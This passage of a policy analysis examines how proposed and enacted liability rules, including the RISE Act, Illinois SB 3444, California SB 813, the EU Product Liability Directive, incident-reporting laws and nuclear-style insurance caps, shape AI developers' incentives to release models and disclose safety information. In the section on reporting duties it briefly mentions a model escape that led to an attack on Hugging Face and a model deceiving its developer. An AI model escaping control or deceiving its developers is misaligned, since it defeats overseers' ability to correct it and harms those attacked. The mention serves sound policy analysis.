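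Legal costs are also too small to explain why so few companies build frontier models. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors equals about two weeks of its spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Lawsuits could still affect who has access to models by discouraging American developers from publishing weights. For now, that would probably change the four-month lag very little, because Chinese developers could keep publishing theirs. It would matter more if they also stopped, since outsiders would have few other sources of a nearly up-to-date model.

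## Legal rules that could reduce the incentive to withhold

Lawmakers can encourage developers to publish more without abolishing lawsuits. They can protect developers that disclose what they know, penalise those that avoid finding out, impose duties that also cover unreleased models, or limit a developer's worst-case losses. The table shows the likely direction of each effect, compared with the current position of a frontier developer in most American states.

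| Rule | Status in late November 2026 | Access | Weights | Information | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for errors in professionals' work (federal RISE Act) | Proposed | More, for professional tools | Little effect | More | Slightly lower |
| Immunity for catastrophes (Illinois SB 3444) | Proposed, back in committee since May | More | More open release | Slightly more | Unclear |
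| Voluntary audits that courts may consider (California SB 813) | Signed, with criteria for auditors due by 2028 | Little effect | Slightly more open release | Slightly more | Little effect |
| Extra damages for failing to investigate | Academic proposal | Little effect | Less open release in one version | More | Slightly higher |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products new to the market after 8 December 2026 | Possibly less in Europe | Favours non-commercial release | More for courts than for the public | Unclear |
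| Reporting and audit duties | In force in California, due in New York in January, passed by the Illinois legislature | Less reason to keep models in-house | Little effect | More, mainly for officials | Slightly higher |
| Damage caps with compulsory insurance | In force for nuclear power | More from the cap, less from the insurance | Less open release | More within the industry | Higher |
| General federal override of state liability | Proposed | More | More open release | Less | Unclear |

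### Protection in exchange for disclosure

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would bar lawsuits against AI developers over errors their products make when doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment. The model card describes the training data sources, tests, performance and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including any that users cannot normally see.

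The conditions are fairly strict. A developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault, and could lose its immunity if a missed update led to harm. But the 30 days for a fault start only when the developer discovers it, so this rule gives the developer little reason to look for faults.

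The bill addresses the problem that DuPont's withdrawal from medical implants illustrates, because a frontier developer that feared medical claims would have less reason to forbid medical uses of its model. Start-ups would benefit directly, because the bill also protects companies that modify another developer's model or sell it under their own name. The bill would not affect the suits over ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers or gunmen, because those conversations did not involve a professional serving a client. It also does not protect developers against copyright claims, so publishing their training data sources could still be expensive.

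Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, a statement from her office, argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. A year later the bill was still in the Senate commerce committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

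The main objection is that immunity removes a reason to take care. Suppose a $1 million repair to a diagnostic tool would prevent $5 million of harm to patients. An immune developer would have no legal reason to pay for it, unless ignoring the fault counted as recklessness, which the bill does not protect. Doctors could stop buying the tool, but they know much less than the developer about how it fails.

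Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect a developer from liability for catastrophic harm if the developer had published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a report on its tests when it released the model. The protection would not apply if the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill covers harm that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a weapon of mass destruction, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human.

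These conditions require less information than the RISE Act does. The developer writes its own protocol, must publish only a high-level summary of its procedures, and can redact proprietary information without giving reasons. It could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. The journalist Camryn Cutinello describes the bill as an OpenAI initiative. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) notes that OpenAI had previously focused mainly on opposing restrictive bills, and that critics find this one unusually permissive.

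SB 3444 would probably lead to more open release. A company that published a model's weights could qualify for protection, because the conditions do not require a developer to keep control of the model, but a company that used the model only in-house apparently could not, because the protection depends on what it publishes at release. Some of the additional open releases could be worse for society than hosted access. In the worked example with the more dangerous open weights, suppose again that catastrophes account for 190 of the 200 in expected harm. With immunity for catastrophes, the firm would pay at most 10 and publish the weights, although society would be 40 better off with hosted access.

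A developer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe already has too little incentive to prevent one, and the immunity would remove much of the incentive it has left. The bill has made little progress. The Illinois senate extended its committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

California considered a milder form of protection and then dropped it. Earlier drafts of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

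The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such presumption. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over AI harm. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving expert auditors, and no developer has to hire one. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

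Even this weak rule could matter to a developer that is unsure what courts expect. In the worked example, the firm earns $100 million from hosted access and is sure that no court would find it negligent for offering it. If the firm thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a court would find it negligent for publishing the weights, publishing them is worth $96 million to it. An audit that cut that chance to 25 per cent would raise the value to $105 million, so the firm would pay up to $5 million for the audit and then publish the weights.

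The effect on public information is likely to be small. The approved auditors must report their methods and funding each year, but not what they found in any particular model. A developer may also hire an auditor only when it expects a good result, since a plaintiff could try to use a bad one against it.

### Penalties for not knowing

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider penalties for developers that avoid learning about harm. A developer that lost an injury case would pay damages on top of compensation if it had neither discovered and disclosed the incident nor taken reasonable steps to do so. Another version would penalise a developer that had not hired competent, independent evaluators to check periodically for that kind of risk. These are proposals in a law review article, and no legislature appears to have adopted them.

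The extra damages might have to be very large. In the earlier example of a model with a 10 per cent chance of a $100 million fault that nobody can repair, the developer expects to pay $10 million if it runs the test and $3 million if it does not. To make skipping the test equally expensive, a court would have to add $233 million to the $100 million in compensation. If the victims' chance of winning without the test result were 10 per cent instead of 30, the court would have to add $900 million. The extra damages therefore have to be largest for the faults that outsiders find hardest to prove.

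Extra damages also have no effect on a company that compensation alone would bankrupt. For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan suggests making officers and directors personally liable if the company had no independent evaluators. This might influence executives even when their company would go bankrupt anyway, although their own wealth would cover very little of the harm.

One of his proposals could increase withholding. After a catastrophe, it would penalise a developer for not using a safety precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm. Unless the law made an exception, an open developer could be penalised for lacking precautions that only a hosted service can take, such as monitoring users.

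Independent evaluation would probably give outsiders more information, but small developers would find it harder to afford than large ones. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability could fully offset the incentive not to investigate. In 2024 he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, but he has changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging. He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before anyone gets hurt.

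### Europe's rules of evidence

In Europe, a company that refuses to hand over evidence will soon find it harder to win a product liability case. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that enter the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It also treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

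If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

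Under a further rule, if proving the defect or its link to the injury would be excessively difficult, even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of the kind of technology that may cause such difficulty. A claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to qualify.

These rules discourage companies from hiding test results more than they encourage them to run tests. The duty to disclose can require a company to organise existing information into a new document, but not to run new experiments. A company can also defend itself by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible to anyone at the time. Its own ignorance is no excuse, but when only the developer can study an unreleased model, its failure to investigate may keep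 everyone else ignorant too. Finland will not allow this defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of how member states are applying the directive.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A university that published a model for research would normally be exempt. If a company then built the model into a product, the company would be liable for the model's defects. This protects non-commercial developers and still gives victims somebody to sue.

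The free-software exemption would be much less useful to a frontier developer. Supplying a product free of charge can still be a commercial activity, for example if the supplier collects users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software. Some published models also have licences that restrict their use, so they may not count as free software. A company that published weights to attract customers to its cloud service could therefore struggle to claim the exemption.

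Other parts of the directive reduce the burden on open developers even when they are commercial. A company that substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and then supplies it to customers becomes liable as a manufacturer. A developer that can still update its product, as it can with hosted access, remains responsible for defects that its updates cause. A larger company that uses a small firm's software in its product can also agree not to try to recover damages from that firm, although victims can still sue either.

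Developers may be able to avoid these rules by deploying models only internally. The directive can cover a product that a company makes for its own use, but only once somebody uses it commercially in the EU. An American developer that kept a model on its own servers and used it only in California would seem to fall outside the directive. The directive also compensates only individuals, and excludes property they use only for work, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

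Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, while five countries, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will be able to order disclosure from suppliers and regulators as well as the defendant, but if a supplier or regulator refuses, the court will not presume that the product was defective.

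German critics disagreed about whether the rules went too far. At a hearing described in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce said the bill did too little to protect trade secrets and could make products more expensive. Felix Methmann, from a federation of consumer groups, wanted victims to be able to demand information before they sued. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for that. He expected companies to hand over favourable evidence early to discourage hopeless suits, because they knew a court could order disclosure later.

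The German parliament later added a procedure that protects trade secrets by having experts review the evidence. Such protections may make disclosure easier for companies to accept, but they also keep much of the disclosed information from the public. Strict liability could lead developers to delay some releases in Europe, as it led the firm in the worked example to give up open weights.

### Duties that apply whether or not anyone sues

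If the law requires every large developer to report accidents, a developer that reports one is not volunteering evidence that its rivals can withhold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and to report on each new model before release. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

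The definition of a reportable incident leaves a large gap because most of its categories involve death, injury or catastrophe. An escape like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face might not count unless a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a significantly greater risk of catastrophe.

The penalty may also be too small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation. Suppose an incident report would help plaintiffs and add $20 million to the developer's expected damages. A developer that cared only about money would stay silent even if it was certain to pay the fine. Concealment could increase its damages, but only if plaintiffs found out. The state exempts these incident reports from public-records requests, which should make developers more willing to file them, but a plaintiff may still be able to get the developer's own copy through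 discovery.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the legislature passed on 29 May 2026, would go further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's analysis, calls the audit requirement the first of its kind. Only state officials could enforce the law. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Anthropic was among those that requested or recommended amendments, one of which clarified that the bill creates no civil liability.

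These laws can reduce the incentive to keep a model in-house, because some duties apply even if the model is never released. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. BillTrack50 (2026) lists a similar requirement in the Illinois bill, along with rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. A developer that withheld a model from customers would still have to assess it and let auditors check its work.

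The main objection to audits is that they add another fixed cost. Illinois limits the duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so most start-ups would not have to pay. The threshold reduces the effect on concentration but does not remove it. For the same audit, a developer just above the threshold would pay about a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as a company with revenue of $50 billion.

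Independent investigations are also expensive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Small organisations may be unable to do such work without the developer's help. SB 813 lets auditors approved under it charge developers market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

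Employees can reveal problems that an audit misses. California forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but only if those employees are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed the same danger would have to rely on other employment laws. California also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Managers might respond to these rules by showing test results to fewer people.

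Outside testers have weaker protection. A researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour in a hosted model may break the developer's terms of service and lose her account. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but a developer can still sue the researcher or suspend her account. AI researchers have proposed a safe harbour in which developers would promise not to sue or suspend people who test responsibly. Much of this protection is unnecessary when a model's weights are published, since a researcher can test her own copy without an account.

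### Caps, insurance and compensation funds

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance for American nuclear reactors with a limit on damages. The operator of a large reactor has to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its large reactors, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. Neither the operators nor their suppliers have to pay damages above that limit, and Congress decides whether to provide more. After the most serious accidents, victims do not have to prove negligence. Congress renewed the scheme in 2024 for another 40 years.

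The nuclear industry's liability pool gives victims money that a single operator might not have, and gives operators a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up a joint safety organisation that inspects plants and shares lessons within the industry but keeps its detailed findings private. A similar pool for AI might lead developers to tell each other about accidents that they would never disclose to the public.

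There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each would have to promise more. Five developers would need to promise about $3 billion each to match the $16 billion. Anthropic could have paid that from its cash in mid-2026, but a newcomer might have to raise the money before it had any customers. The newcomer would pay less if contributions depended on how much computing power each company used. A $16 billion pool would still cover less than 2 per cent of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The cap would leave victims or taxpayers to pay the rest and weaken developers' incentive to prevent the catastrophe.

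Compulsory insurance without a cap would preserve more of that incentive, but developers might be unable to buy it. Specialist AI policies cover at most about $50 million per customer, so a requirement of $500 million would exclude companies without large reserves. Open weights would probably be the hardest to insure because insurers could not count the copies or monitor their use, so the requirement could effectively ban open release.

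An industry compensation fund could pay victims without making them prove fault, as the American vaccine programme does. Financing it with a charge for each hosted user would encourage developers to use models internally instead of releasing them, while a charge on the computing power used for training would be the same whether or not they released the model. But a flat charge would not reward careful developers, and victims who accepted payment without suing would not obtain developers' internal documents.

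The EU's directive does not allow national law to limit a manufacturer's total liability, so Germany is abolishing its €85 million cap, according to DOCMA's *Was das neue Produkthaftungsgesetz für Kreative bedeutet*. Member states may set up schemes to compensate victims when the responsible company is insolvent, preferably without public money. Methmann suggested a fund like the one that repays German holidaymakers when a travel company fails.

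### Federal override of state law

Most of the injury suits against AI developers rely on state law, so Congress could end many of them with a single statute. The RISE Act would override state claims only for errors in professionals' work, and would not affect claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation. In 2025, the House passed a much broader measure, a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. PYMNTS reports that it covered state rules on design, performance, documentation and liability. Ordinary negligence suits might have survived, because the House version exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

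The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft legislation to override them. An executive order cannot abolish state negligence law by itself, so overriding state law would still require an act of Congress or a successful court challenge to a particular law.

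Supporters of a single national standard argue that different rules in each state discourage investment. A national standard could help small developers most, since a large company can more easily afford lawyers in 50 states. It could also make open release less risky, because a developer cannot keep downloaded weights out of the states with the strictest laws.

The main objection to a federal override of state law is that it might not put anything adequate in its place. It would reduce developers' incentive to make models safe as well as their incentive to withhold them. Plaintiffs and state attorneys general would also lose the discovery and subpoenas that state-law claims make possible. A federal law that required testing, incident reports and outside audits could replace some of that information, but the 2025 moratorium included no such requirements.
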